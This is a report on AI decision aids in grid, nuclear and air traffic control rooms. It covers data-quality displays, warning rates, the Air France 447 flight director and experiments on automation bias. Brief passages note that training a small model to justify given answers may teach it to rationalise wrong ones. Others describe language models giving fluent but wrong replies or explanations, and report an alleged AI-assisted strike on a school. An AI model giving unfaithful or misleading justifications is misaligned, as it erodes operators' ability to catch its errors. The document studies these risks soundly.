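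The grid operator MISO has built an assistant that answers questions about operating procedures. Parran's *Building Trust in LLMs* lists five measures of the assistant's quality but gives no scores. One measure, "faithfulness", is whether the citations justify the answer. This is easier to check than whether a model's stated reasoning describes how it produced an output. A faithful answer can still be wrong, for instance if the cited procedure is out of date, so MISO measures separately whether answers are true.

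California's grid operator, CAISO, uses language-model agents to review planned outages of power stations and lines. Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, before the human reviewers start work. One agent answers questions about procedures and cites its sources. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, and gives no figures for errors or missed problems. When asked how to test for missed events, a panel that included CAISO recommended comparing results with those of older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But reviewers who start from a list of flagged outages may look less carefully at the others, as controllers may when some aircraft are highlighted.

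Two other grid assistants keep their data on the operator's premises. One is GridCompanion, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April. It helps control room staff with their analyses but does not act on the grid, according to VDE (2026). The other is SEA-IT, an alarm dashboard that Choi (2026) describes in *Control Room of the Future*. Choi lists extreme cases missing from the training data as one of the obstacles to using AI in grid control.

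In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave 14 past papers from the US exam in reactor fundamentals to a language model small enough to run offline on one workstation. At first the model answered 52% of the questions correctly and reached the 80% pass mark on none of the papers. After further training, and with access to reference handbooks, it passed eight. The exam doesn't cover emergency procedures or the rules of a particular plant, which a crew would most want to ask about in an accident.

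The further training also raises a concern about faithfulness. A stronger model received the correct answers to 3,577 practice questions and wrote step-by-step explanations of why they were correct. Training on these explanations improved the smaller model's scores, but it also trained the model to justify a given answer, which is worrying because the model may later have to explain a wrong one.

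The language model in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, by Lee, Cha and colleagues, also takes actions. In one experiment it dealt with an abnormal boron concentration, and in another it wrote a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. Like the exam, these experiments tested the software but did not test whether a crew would notice its mistakes.

Controllers have helped design explanations more generally. For *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) held workshops with expert controllers on what automation should be allowed to do and what it should explain. The resulting interface gives short reasons that a controller can act on, rather than supporting an open-ended conversation.

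### Fluent wording and misplaced trust

A language model can sound competent even when its answer is wrong. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a light aircraft over San Francisco Bay, using the pilot's real radio calls. The models reliably produced the form of controllers' speech but often got the operational content wrong. In one exchange, the controller should have ended radar service and given the pilot the next frequency, but a model replied only "Roger". Because "Roger" is a normal radio reply, the wording gave no hint that anything was missing. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, the model gave the correct instruction.

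Operators often judge a colleague's answer partly by how it is delivered, and a hesitant answer gives them a reason to check again. With a language model, this cue may be missing or misleading. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, distinguishes two resulting errors: relying on an unreliable model and neglecting a reliable one.

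To tell whether better wording helps, evaluators have to measure how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a diagnostic program is right 90 times out of 100. Given only fault codes, a crew acts on 60 of the 90 right diagnoses and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. With written explanations, it acts on 81 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The crew now accepts 90% of both, so the explanations have made it more trusting but no better at telling right from wrong. If it had acted on 81 right diagnoses and only 2 wrong ones, the explanations would have given it usable information. A survey of operators' trust in the system couldn't distinguish these outcomes.

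The gain is most plausible where the operator has the time and means to check the reply. CAISO's staff now find a procedure in seconds instead of minutes, and can then read it themselves. A reactor crew could compare a narrated diagnosis with the residuals if the display showed both. A self-explaining model that advises a turn gives the controller little to check except the turn itself, and its reasons might raise the controller's confidence more than they improve the decision.

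An explanation must also be short enough to read in the time available. GPT-4's reply about TC 117 is about 130 words long and would take half a minute to read. That is acceptable when a sensor needs recalibrating, but too long when a controller has 47 seconds. The useful content would fit on one line: "TC 117 suspect: the readings agree only when it is left out."

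## Showing operators whether the data can be trusted

A message such as "TC 117 suspect" helps a crew only if they know which advisories depend on that thermometer, what value the software is using instead, and where to find an independent reading. A display can show most of this with a few marks beside each value.

### Quality marks, age and source

Control systems commonly mark each value as good, suspect or bad. A good value has passed every check. A bad value has failed a check that leaves little doubt, such as a test for a cut wire. The evidence for a suspect value is mixed. Many values fit none of these categories. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, notes that validation can confirm a value, reject it or fail to determine whether it is right. A pressure reading from a single sensor may belong to the last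 group. Marking it "good" would wrongly imply that it had been compared with other data, so "unchecked" is more accurate.

The table shows what a display could attach to aircraft A's frozen track.

| Information | For A's position | Use to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Suspect: unchanged in the last reports | Hold the turn until another source confirms it |
| Age | 45 seconds | A has flown about 6 miles since then |
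| Source | North radar | Look at a different radar |
| Measured or estimated | Measured | The position was once real and is not a projection |
| Raw readings | Latest position from each radar | See which radar disagrees |

Age is probably the most useful of these, because the controller can convert it into a distance and judge whether it matters.

An advisory depends on many values, so the software also has to combine their marks. The simplest rule gives the advisory the worst mark among its inputs. But with 200 inputs, each wrongly marked suspect 1% of the time and independently of the others, about 87% of advisories would carry a warning. A better rule counts only the inputs that could change the advice. The software can find these by varying each suspect value over its plausible range and rerunning the model. The controller doesn't need to hear that the wind forecast is suspect if every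 plausible wind gives the same turn, but should see a warning beside the turn if a plausible error in A's position would reverse the advice.

### Measured and estimated values

Suppose water flows into and out of a tank at 100 litres a second. Instruments measure the level and the outflow, and software calculates the inflow from them. The level sensor then starts to drift upwards, so the tank seems to gain 5 litres a second. The software displays an inflow of 105, which is consistent with the apparent rise. An operator may respond by reducing the inflow, even though the real level is steady. A separate inflow meter would still read 100 and expose the fault. Without one, the display could at least mark the inflow as calculated from the level, to warn the operator that it does not confirm the level reading.

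NRC describes an experiment on this problem by Reising and Sanderson, in which 44 students diagnosed faults in a simulated pasteurising plant. Half used a conventional piping diagram and half used a graphical display that draws the relationships between values. Within each half, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimal set, with calculated values filling the gaps. The graphical display gave the best diagnoses with the full set and the worst with the minimal one. In every group except the best, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct. Licensed operators might have done better, but expertise helps little when a sensor fault and a real change look the same on the display.

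One failed sensor can also distort an entire graphical display. Neville Moray and colleagues tested a display that joined readings from 35 reactor sensors into a single curve. When one sensor failed, the curve lost its physical meaning, even though the plant was normal. On ordinary gauges, the other 34 readings remained usable. The display did improve detection and diagnosis overall, but this problem is a good reason to keep the raw readings easily accessible.

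The NRC's report suggests presenting measured and calculated values differently. It acknowledges that this is becoming harder because much of the safety-critical information in digital control rooms is calculated.

### US nuclear guidance since 1979

At Three Mile Island, an indicator light misled the crew about a valve because it showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The NRC afterwards called for a safety parameter display system, a screen that gathers the few variables most critical to safety. The NRC's *Reviewing the Safety Parameter Display System* (1984) traces the need for better presentation of data directly to the accident. The commission required that operators be able to assess the plant's safety status from the display "readily and reliably".

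NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) reports a survey of six plants, three of which had serious problems keeping the display available. Some displays gave invalid data, and operators avoided them, "justifiably" in the commission's view. The commission therefore classed those displays as nonfunctional, although they were running. One plant's system had reportedly "never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure". The plants kept no logs of display performance, so the inspectors had to rely on what users and technical staff told them.

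Meanwhile, engineers were trying to validate the data before displaying it. *Validation of critical signals for the safety parameter display system* describes software that combined readings from several sensors into one more reliable value for two reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The software was tested off-line with recorded plant data and simulations, so the tests couldn't show how crews would react when it rejected a reading. By 1989, NRC staff had reviewed installed displays at 57 reactors (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems*, 1989).

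The current guidance is broader. NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, known as NUREG-0700 and last revised in July 2020, covers automation in general and has a section on computerized operator support systems, such as programs that diagnose faults. For these it considers whether the system suits the operator's task, can explain its analysis and indicates how certain it is. Several of its guidelines on automation and computer-based procedures bear directly on input data:

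- The display should show which inputs the automation uses and how good they are.
- Operators should be able to ask for the basis of a recommendation, starting with a brief answer and requesting more detail if they want it.
- The display should warn operators when conditions lie outside the range in which the automation is reliable.
- When a computer-based procedure assesses the plant's status, operators should be able to verify the assessment and override it.

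NUREG-0700 also suggests a color code for the automation's reliability: green when the situation matches the conditions the automation was designed for, yellow when it deviates from them, and red when the automation can no longer be relied on. Like the input monitor that EASA proposes, this code would catch the 70-knot drone but miss the frozen track unless it also accounted for data quality.

In another of its examples, automation hides a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks and a pump automatically keeps it full, the level looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up. The level reading is correct throughout, so a quality mark on it would not reveal the leak. The operator would need to see how hard the pump is working.

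The 2020 revision added a section on degraded instruments and displays, part of which covers the source and quality of information. The guidelines are not mandatory, and NRC reviewers may accept a design that departs from one.

### What to do with the advice when a check fails

Designers have to decide in advance what happens to an advisory when its data fail a check. The software can display the advisory with a warning, recalculate it from substitute data, or withdraw it.

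With a warning, the controller might see "Turn A 15 degrees right" and beneath it "A's position is 45 seconds old". This keeps useful advice available when the fault turns out not to matter. But a hurried controller may read the turn and skip the warning, especially after many false ones. In the running example, the turn would then bring the two aircraft within 1.4 miles of each other. Even a controller who reads both lines has to work out whether 45 seconds is enough to make the turn wrong.

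Substitute data can give a better answer. If the software moves A forward for 45 seconds at its last known speed, it puts A 34 miles from the crossing point and correctly predicts a gap of 5.7 miles without a turn. But the estimate assumes that A has kept its speed and heading. If the speed is uncertain by 20 knots, the position is uncertain by 0.25 miles after 45 seconds and by 1.7 miles after five minutes. If A has turned since the last report, the error could be much larger. The substitute may also share the original fault, as when one spoofed satellite signal affects two data feeds. The display should therefore label the advice as based on an estimate, and the software should stop giving it after a set time.

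Withdrawing the advice protects the controller from a bad turn but removes help when something has already gone wrong. A controller who usually follows the advisories may be out of practice at finding conflicts unaided. If a whole radar fails, the advisories for every aircraft it was tracking could disappear at once. An empty space on the screen is also ambiguous, because it looks the same as "no conflict found". A line such as "No advice for A: position out of date" removes the ambiguity.

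There is slight evidence that operators tolerate missing data better than wrong data. NRC summarises a simulator study in Norway in which two reactor crews each worked through five accident scenarios, four of them with missing or incorrect readings. The operators reported less trust in displays that had given wrong information than in displays with missing data. Faulty instruments caused confusion and delay, and sometimes led the crews to use the wrong procedures. Two crews are far too few to establish that operators tolerate missing data better, and the comparison is based on reported trust rather than performance.

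Whether to substitute a value, withdraw the advice or only warn the operator depends on the fault. Substitution makes sense when a reading has failed and an independent source covers the same quantity. It doesn't help with unfamiliar input, because the readings are right and the model is unsuitable, so withdrawing the advice is safer. A warning alone is suitable mainly for faults that probably won't change the advice.

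### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, shows how withdrawn guidance can mislead a crew.

Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes at 35,000 feet, making the measured airspeeds invalid for about a minute at most. The autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, as designed, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The crew received no direct message that the airspeeds were unreliable. They saw the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and had to work out the common cause themselves. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

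The A330 has a flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show the pilot how to pitch and bank. The bars are an advisory in the sense used here because they move the aircraft only if the pilot follows them. When the airspeeds became invalid, the bars disappeared. They reappeared several times, whenever the computers had speeds that seemed consistent. They returned in a mode that targeted the aircraft's vertical speed at that moment, so while the aircraft was climbing too steeply, following them meant continuing to climb. The BEA could not establish whether the pilot followed the bars but thought they might have encouraged him to keep the nose up. The procedure for unreliable airspeed called for switching the flight director off, which the crew did not do.

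Removing the bars was reasonable, but restoring them automatically was more dangerous because their return suggested that the guidance was sound again. Consistent speeds meant that the computers could calculate a command, but that command could still be wrong for an aircraft close to a stall. The BEA recommended reviewing the conditions under which the bars reappear, including whether the crew should have to restore them. Decision-support systems could similarly keep withdrawn advice off the screen until the operator asks for it and sees why it was withdrawn.

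The stall warning had a similar flaw. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers treated as invalid once the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The crew could easily have taken the silence as a sign of recovery, although the warning had stopped only because the computers had no usable data.

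### Why most warnings are false

When real faults are rare, most warnings from data checks are false, as they are with detectors of unfamiliar input. Suppose that 1 advisory in 1,000 rests on bad data, and that a check catches 95% of these and gives false alarms on 1% of the others. Over 100,000 advisories, the check would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its warnings would be false.

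| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound data | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 warnings, or about 9%, are real. A controller who receives 200 advisories a shift would see about two warnings per shift, and a real one roughly every five shifts, so they could understandably start ignoring them. The warnings are still informative, because data that triggers one has a nearly 9% chance of being bad, compared with 0.1% for data overall.

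Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of warnings to indicate real faults depends on what each warning triggers. If the controller checks a second radar for five seconds after each warning, finding each real fault takes about a minute, which is little time to spend to avoid a conflict. If the system withdraws the advisory after every warning, the controller loses more than ten sound advisories for each bad one.

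This suggests using two thresholds. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 70% of bad data but gives false alarms on just 0.01% of sound data. In 100,000 advisories, it would produce about 80 warnings, of which 70, or 88%, would be real. That is reliable enough to justify withdrawing the advice. When data fails only the looser threshold, the software could mark the data as suspect and leave the advice on the screen. Only 25 of these 1,014 marks, or about 2.5%, would be correct, so they should be unobtrusive and quick to check.

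A second, independent check can help more than a stricter threshold. If the software warns only when the data fails two checks, each as accurate as the original, it catches about 90% of the bad data and gives false alarms on 0.01% of the sound data. Nine in ten warnings would then be real. In practice the gain is smaller, because the same turbulence or network delay may trigger both checks.

The chance that a warning is real also depends on location. Near a conflict zone with heavy satellite interference, 1 advisory in 20 might rest on bad data, and 83% of warnings from the original check would then be real. Controllers there should respond to a warning much more strongly than controllers in quiet airspace, and a display could help by showing that interference has been reported nearby.

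Simulator training can easily teach operators to believe every warning. If half of the advisories in the exercises rest on bad data, 99% of the warnings there will be real. At work only 9% will be, and operators may come to disbelieve them all. Exercises should include many false warnings and teach a short, fixed check that operators carry out after every warning, so that they don't have to guess whether it is real. Operators also need practice with bad data that pass without a warning, because 5 of the 100 bad cases in the table trigger none.

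Operators can learn how much to trust a warning only if they find out afterwards whether it was real. The organisation therefore has to log each warning and its outcome. The plants in the 1986 survey did not do this for their displays.

### Idaho's "trust but verify" display

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, has developed a display that presents a model's diagnosis as one source of evidence among several. Its users are maintenance staff who monitor the pumps that supply a nuclear plant with cooling water, so they generally have far more time than a controller. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call the approach "trust but verify" and derive it from the safety culture of nuclear plants, where staff do not base a decision on a single source of data.

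The main screen shows the current plant readings beside the model's diagnosis, its confidence and a measure of novelty (how far the current data are from the training data). A graph shows where a chosen reading falls among past values. If the model diagnoses fouling because the cooling water is warming too much, the user can see at once that the temperature difference is unusually high.

Walker and colleagues give a strong reason for showing operators how novel an input is as well as how confident the model is. They trained several models to predict a motor's temperature and tested them on unusual readings. Each model gave a range that was supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges from a model that averages many decision trees contained it for 43% of the unusual readings closest to the training data and 4% of those furthest from it. Another model gave nearly the same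 default answer for all the furthest readings, with a narrow range that never contained the true value. A user who saw only the range would have thought that answer was precise.

A novelty mark would need a strict limit, though, because even for the least unusual of these readings, 43% is far below the promised 95%. A user shouldn't rely on the stated range just because a reading is slightly unusual.

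The team showed a reduced version of the display at a conference and surveyed 32 people. Twenty-seven agreed that it gave enough information for them to trust the recommendation, and nobody disagreed. Only seven would trust the model over their own conclusion if the two conflicted, while nine would not and 16 were neutral. Few if any respondents were intended users, and the survey measured willingness to trust without testing whether the trust was deserved.

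A later version, called VIPER, has more models and more information. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, asked plant employees what was missing or unnecessary. Of the 22 who answered the question about unnecessary information, 17 said that nothing was unnecessary. Several people wanted layers, with an overview first and details on demand, and three wanted each reading shown against its normal limits. These wishes are compatible, but layering can hide problems with the data. If the age of a reading is two layers down, a user who is satisfied with the overview will never see it. A layered display should therefore show any failed data check in the overview, even when the details are in a lower layer.

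Seven people with maintenance experience then tried VIPER remotely while a researcher operated it for them. Six correctly identified the current diagnosis, and the mean rating for ease of use was 5.2 out of 7. Some found the display complex, and its check boxes confused most of them. The study tested whether people could read the display but not whether they would notice a wrong diagnosis.

VIPER also uses language models to explain the screen. In one published example, the model expanded the label "DT" as "Digital Thermometer", but it stands for differential temperature, the difference between two temperatures. A user who believed the explanation might look for a faulty thermometer that doesn't exist and overlook the two readings used to calculate the value.

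### Presenting diagnoses to reactor operators

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe a screen that helps control room crews decide which procedure to open after an alarm. It shows the most likely diagnosis in a yellow panel, which operators can select to see the other candidates and the model's confidence in each. Another panel shows the time left before the reactor would shut down automatically. A plant diagram colours the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis.

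The panel for verifying the diagnosis is the most useful for catching a mistake. Each procedure has written entry conditions, such as a pressure below a set value. The panel lists which conditions are met and shows the current readings, limits and trends. An operator can therefore reject a diagnosis whose procedure doesn't match the state of the plant, without knowing how the model works. But if the model and the entry conditions use the same faulty sensor, the sensor may cause a wrong diagnosis and also make the conditions for its procedure appear to be met.

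Cho and Lee's screen lists sensor faults in the same panel, in grey, and only when the software has found one. This avoids clutter, but an empty list could mean that the sensors passed their checks, that the checks had stopped running or that no check exists for a given sensor. A short line such as "42 of 45 signals checked, no faults" would distinguish these. The layout also places the sensor results after the diagnosis, the remaining time and the likely causes, so the crew may already have settled on an explanation before reading them. A fault that could change the diagnosis would be safer displayed beside it.

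Cho and Lee acknowledge that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably outside their training data. None of the seven areas on their screen is dedicated to showing operators when inputs fall outside that data, which Idaho's novelty measure does show. Cho and Lee have built the interface but not yet evaluated it with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure response time and diagnostic accuracy.

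### Records that no sensor test can check

Some advice depends on records of facts that no instrument measures continuously, such as what a building is used for. Such a record can be correct when someone writes it and become false later without any visible change. Range checks, comparisons between copies and residual checks do not detect the error. If 2% of buildings changed use each year, about 18% of ten-year-old records would be wrong.

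Operators may have relied on outdated data in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the cause is not officially established.

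Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

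If outdated intelligence was the cause, the software could have processed the record as designed. A recent satellite image might show that the building was still standing but not who was inside. Several databases might match because they all contain data from one old survey, which is another form of common-cause failure.

For such records, a display needs to show when somebody last observed the fact, how they observed it, and whether anyone has confirmed it since. The date on the file isn't enough, because software may have copied or edited the file yesterday without anyone looking at the building. The permitted age of an observation should depend on the consequences of a mistake. A controller who turns an aircraft wrongly may see the error on the next radar returns and correct it, but nobody can reverse a strike. A system could withhold a recommendation to strike until someone has made a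 fresh observation.

More reviewers can't replace that observation, because reviewers who have only the old record can confirm that the recommendation matches it but can't tell whether the record is still true.

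## Whether explanations help operators reject wrong advice

A display can give an operator the reasons for the AI's advice and the results of data checks, but only an experiment can show whether this information improves the operator's decisions. The experiment should measure whether operators accept good advice and reject bad advice, not how much they trust the AI or how often they accept its advice. There are four possible outcomes, because operators can accept or reject advice that is either good or bad.

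| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| Operator rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Researchers also call overreliance "misuse" or a "commission error", and underreliance "disuse". Reliance is appropriate when both are rare.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for counting how often operators accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Suppose an AI tool suggests 200 turns to an air traffic controller, and 190 are right. A controller who accepts all 200 makes the right choice 95% of the time but catches none of the 10 bad turns. A controller who rejects 8 of the bad turns and, by mistake, 12 of the good ones is right 93% of the time but accepts only 2 bad turns. Rejecting a good turn usually causes some delay and a slightly longer route, while accepting a bad one can bring two aircraft too close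 together.

An experiment can measure overreliance only if it includes wrong advice. Most of the published trials with air traffic controllers describe none.

### Trials with air traffic controllers

The European project MAHALO tested whether air traffic controllers respond better to advice in their own style or to advice that comes with more information. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the 2022 trial. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the researchers analysed data from 32 of them.

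Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they worked through 18 short runs in which software proposed a turn. The advice imitated the controller's own solutions, imitated those of the whole group, or was meant to be the best solution regardless of anyone's preferences. The display showed the new heading as a line, alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or with both the diagram and a written reason that included the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display.

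The kind of advice affected how much controllers agreed with it, but not consistently. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice modelled on their own solutions, while in one Swedish scenario they agreed less. One likely reason is that the personal models were weak, since each was based on only six solutions to the same conflict, and most controllers had not solved it the same way every time.

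The amount of information had no significant main effect. Where there were signs of an effect, controllers who preferred a different spacing tended to agree with the advice less when they were shown more detail. In another Italian scenario, the advised spacing between the aircraft was 7.7 miles. With the fullest display, the half of the controllers whose usual spacing was closer to this typically left it unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. These comparisons are exploratory. Seven measures, three displays and four sets of data gave 84 possible comparisons, of which eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance.

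Westin and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the display failed, because extra information is meant to let controllers judge whether advice suits the situation, not to make them agree. That is reasonable, but the trial can't show that they judged well. The researchers don't report giving any deliberately wrong advice, so a controller who changed a turn was usually replacing one safe solution with another. The Italian version also had no button for rejecting the advice outright.

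In *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), the MAHALO team concludes that transparency isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. But a controller doesn't know in advance whether it is, so they have to check.

Controllers sometimes reject good advice too. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, describes an earlier project in which researchers disguised recordings of 16 controllers' own past solutions as automated advice. Some controllers rejected their own solutions when they believed a machine had produced them. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that controllers are checking advice carefully.

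ARTIMATION, another European project, tested three displays on 21 participants. Hurter, Degas and colleagues report 11 experts and 10 students in the method section of *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, but 10 experts and 11 students in the abstract. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds. The plain display showed only the chosen solution. A heat map added the other paths the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

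Participants watched a conflict develop for 45 seconds, studied the advice for up to a minute and then drew their own solution. They understood the plain display better than the storyboard. All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster, and some participants warned that the heat map hid important information on the radar screen. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. The researchers do not report planting errors in the advice, and their "task performance" results are participants' opinions about whether the tool would help them at work. Scoring the solutions participants drew after a mixture of good and bad advice would have come much closer to measuring reliance.

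A 2019 experiment at Delft University of Technology split 16 participants between two displays. One stated the variables behind the software's advice, and the other let participants infer them. Acceptance, workload and frustration did not differ significantly, but with eight people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference in acceptance. The group with the explicit display received more short-term collision alerts, which suggests that extra information can draw attention away from the traffic.

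In the Spanish-led TAPAS project, Valle, Lema and colleagues ran three days of simulations of two high-altitude sectors controlled from Madrid, reported in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. In some runs, the software carried out its own solutions while the controller monitored it, and the researchers made it malfunction. The controllers noticed and took over every time.

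This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues don't report the number of controllers or runs, and they attribute the result to the controllers' training. They didn't compare runs with and without explanations. A program that stops resolving conflicts is also easier to notice than one that gives a plausible turn based on a false position. In ordinary runs, controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with, as long as these solved the conflict.

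Most recent work has not tested whether explanations help operators reject wrong advice. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework to the agents themselves. In the Project Bluebird sessions, researchers recorded controllers' opinions of two programs but did not count how often controllers accepted the programs' errors.

### Operators given a wrong diagnosis

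The clearest evidence on overreliance comes from a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. An automated aid diagnosed faults such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels, flow rates and graphs for ten seconds each. They had all practised diagnosing faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

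Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey published *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* in 2008, and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey published *Misuse of automation* in 2010. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that took over different amounts of the work.

| Experiment | Earlier experience of failure | Participants analysed | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
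|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Half had met missed alarms | 23 | 74% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | None | 44 | 20% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | One false diagnosis | 44 | 5% |
| Manzey and colleagues | None | 42 | 43% |

In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly. The wrong advice, rather than the difficulty of the fault, therefore caused most of the errors.

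People sometimes follow wrong advice because they have stopped checking it, but they can also check it and still miss the error. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier, correct diagnoses, while those who followed it had looked at only 49%. In the 2012 experiment, however, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to expose it. The students who caught it slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

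Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't checked all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them all but couldn't recall them correctly. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, although it was much too low. The remaining student had noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but still followed the aid, without giving a clear reason.

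The researchers call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". It matters for display design because a log showing that a controller opened the second radar doesn't prove that the controller compared the two positions. It also means that more information won't necessarily help.

Even so, the aid was useful overall. With it, students diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. If users accept 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid causes more errors than manual work only when more than about a fifth of its diagnoses are wrong (0.09 / 0.43). This rough estimate assumes that all errors are equally serious and that people wouldn't check more as failures became common. In a reactor, one wrong diagnosis might do more harm than many slow but correct ones.

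Professionals also follow wrong advice, although students in a laboratory may be less careful than people who are responsible for the result. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail in a simulator. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but inaccurate advice led to worse decisions than having no aid, even though the pilots could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something didn't fit. Inaccurate advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the kind of icing. This supports EASA's stricter treatment of software that recommends actions, although in the Berlin experiment the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the kinds of aid.

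Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a similar problem in an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues. They put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Students with only the flight instruments had a much higher response rate than those with the aid.

### Whether meeting failures in training helps

Warnings alone did little in these experiments, so the Berlin researchers also let some students experience the aid's failures. In an early experiment with 24 people, published in 2008, those who had seen the aid give false diagnoses in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail.

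Bahner and colleagues exposed half of their students to two missed alarms in training, in which a fault occurred and the aid stayed silent. When the aid first missed an alarm in the test, 18% of these students overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only received a warning. At the next missed alarm, the figures were 18% and 22%, because by then both groups had experienced one. But the training made no difference when the aid gave a false diagnosis, because the students had learned to distrust the aid only when it was silent.

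This suggests that practice with a frozen radar track may not prepare controllers for an advisory that leaves out a third aircraft, so exercises would have to include each kind of failure.

Reichenbach and colleagues obtained the best result by giving half their students a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 students followed another false diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 others. Over four half-hour blocks, the students given the early false diagnosis checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust gradually recovered but their checking didn't decline, so a questionnaire on trust would not have shown the lasting effect on their behaviour.

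Other researchers are less hopeful. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a clinical study from 2017, also reports that countermeasures, including exposure to failures, have had little success. These conclusions are compatible with the Berlin results if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. The Berlin sessions were also too short to show whether a controller would still check as carefully after three months of correct advice.

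In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue for more work on how people learn to use AI. The students in Reichenbach's study learned from an error they could recognise. To learn this way in real operations, people need to find out afterwards which advice was wrong, as with data warnings.

### Adding explanations to wrong advice

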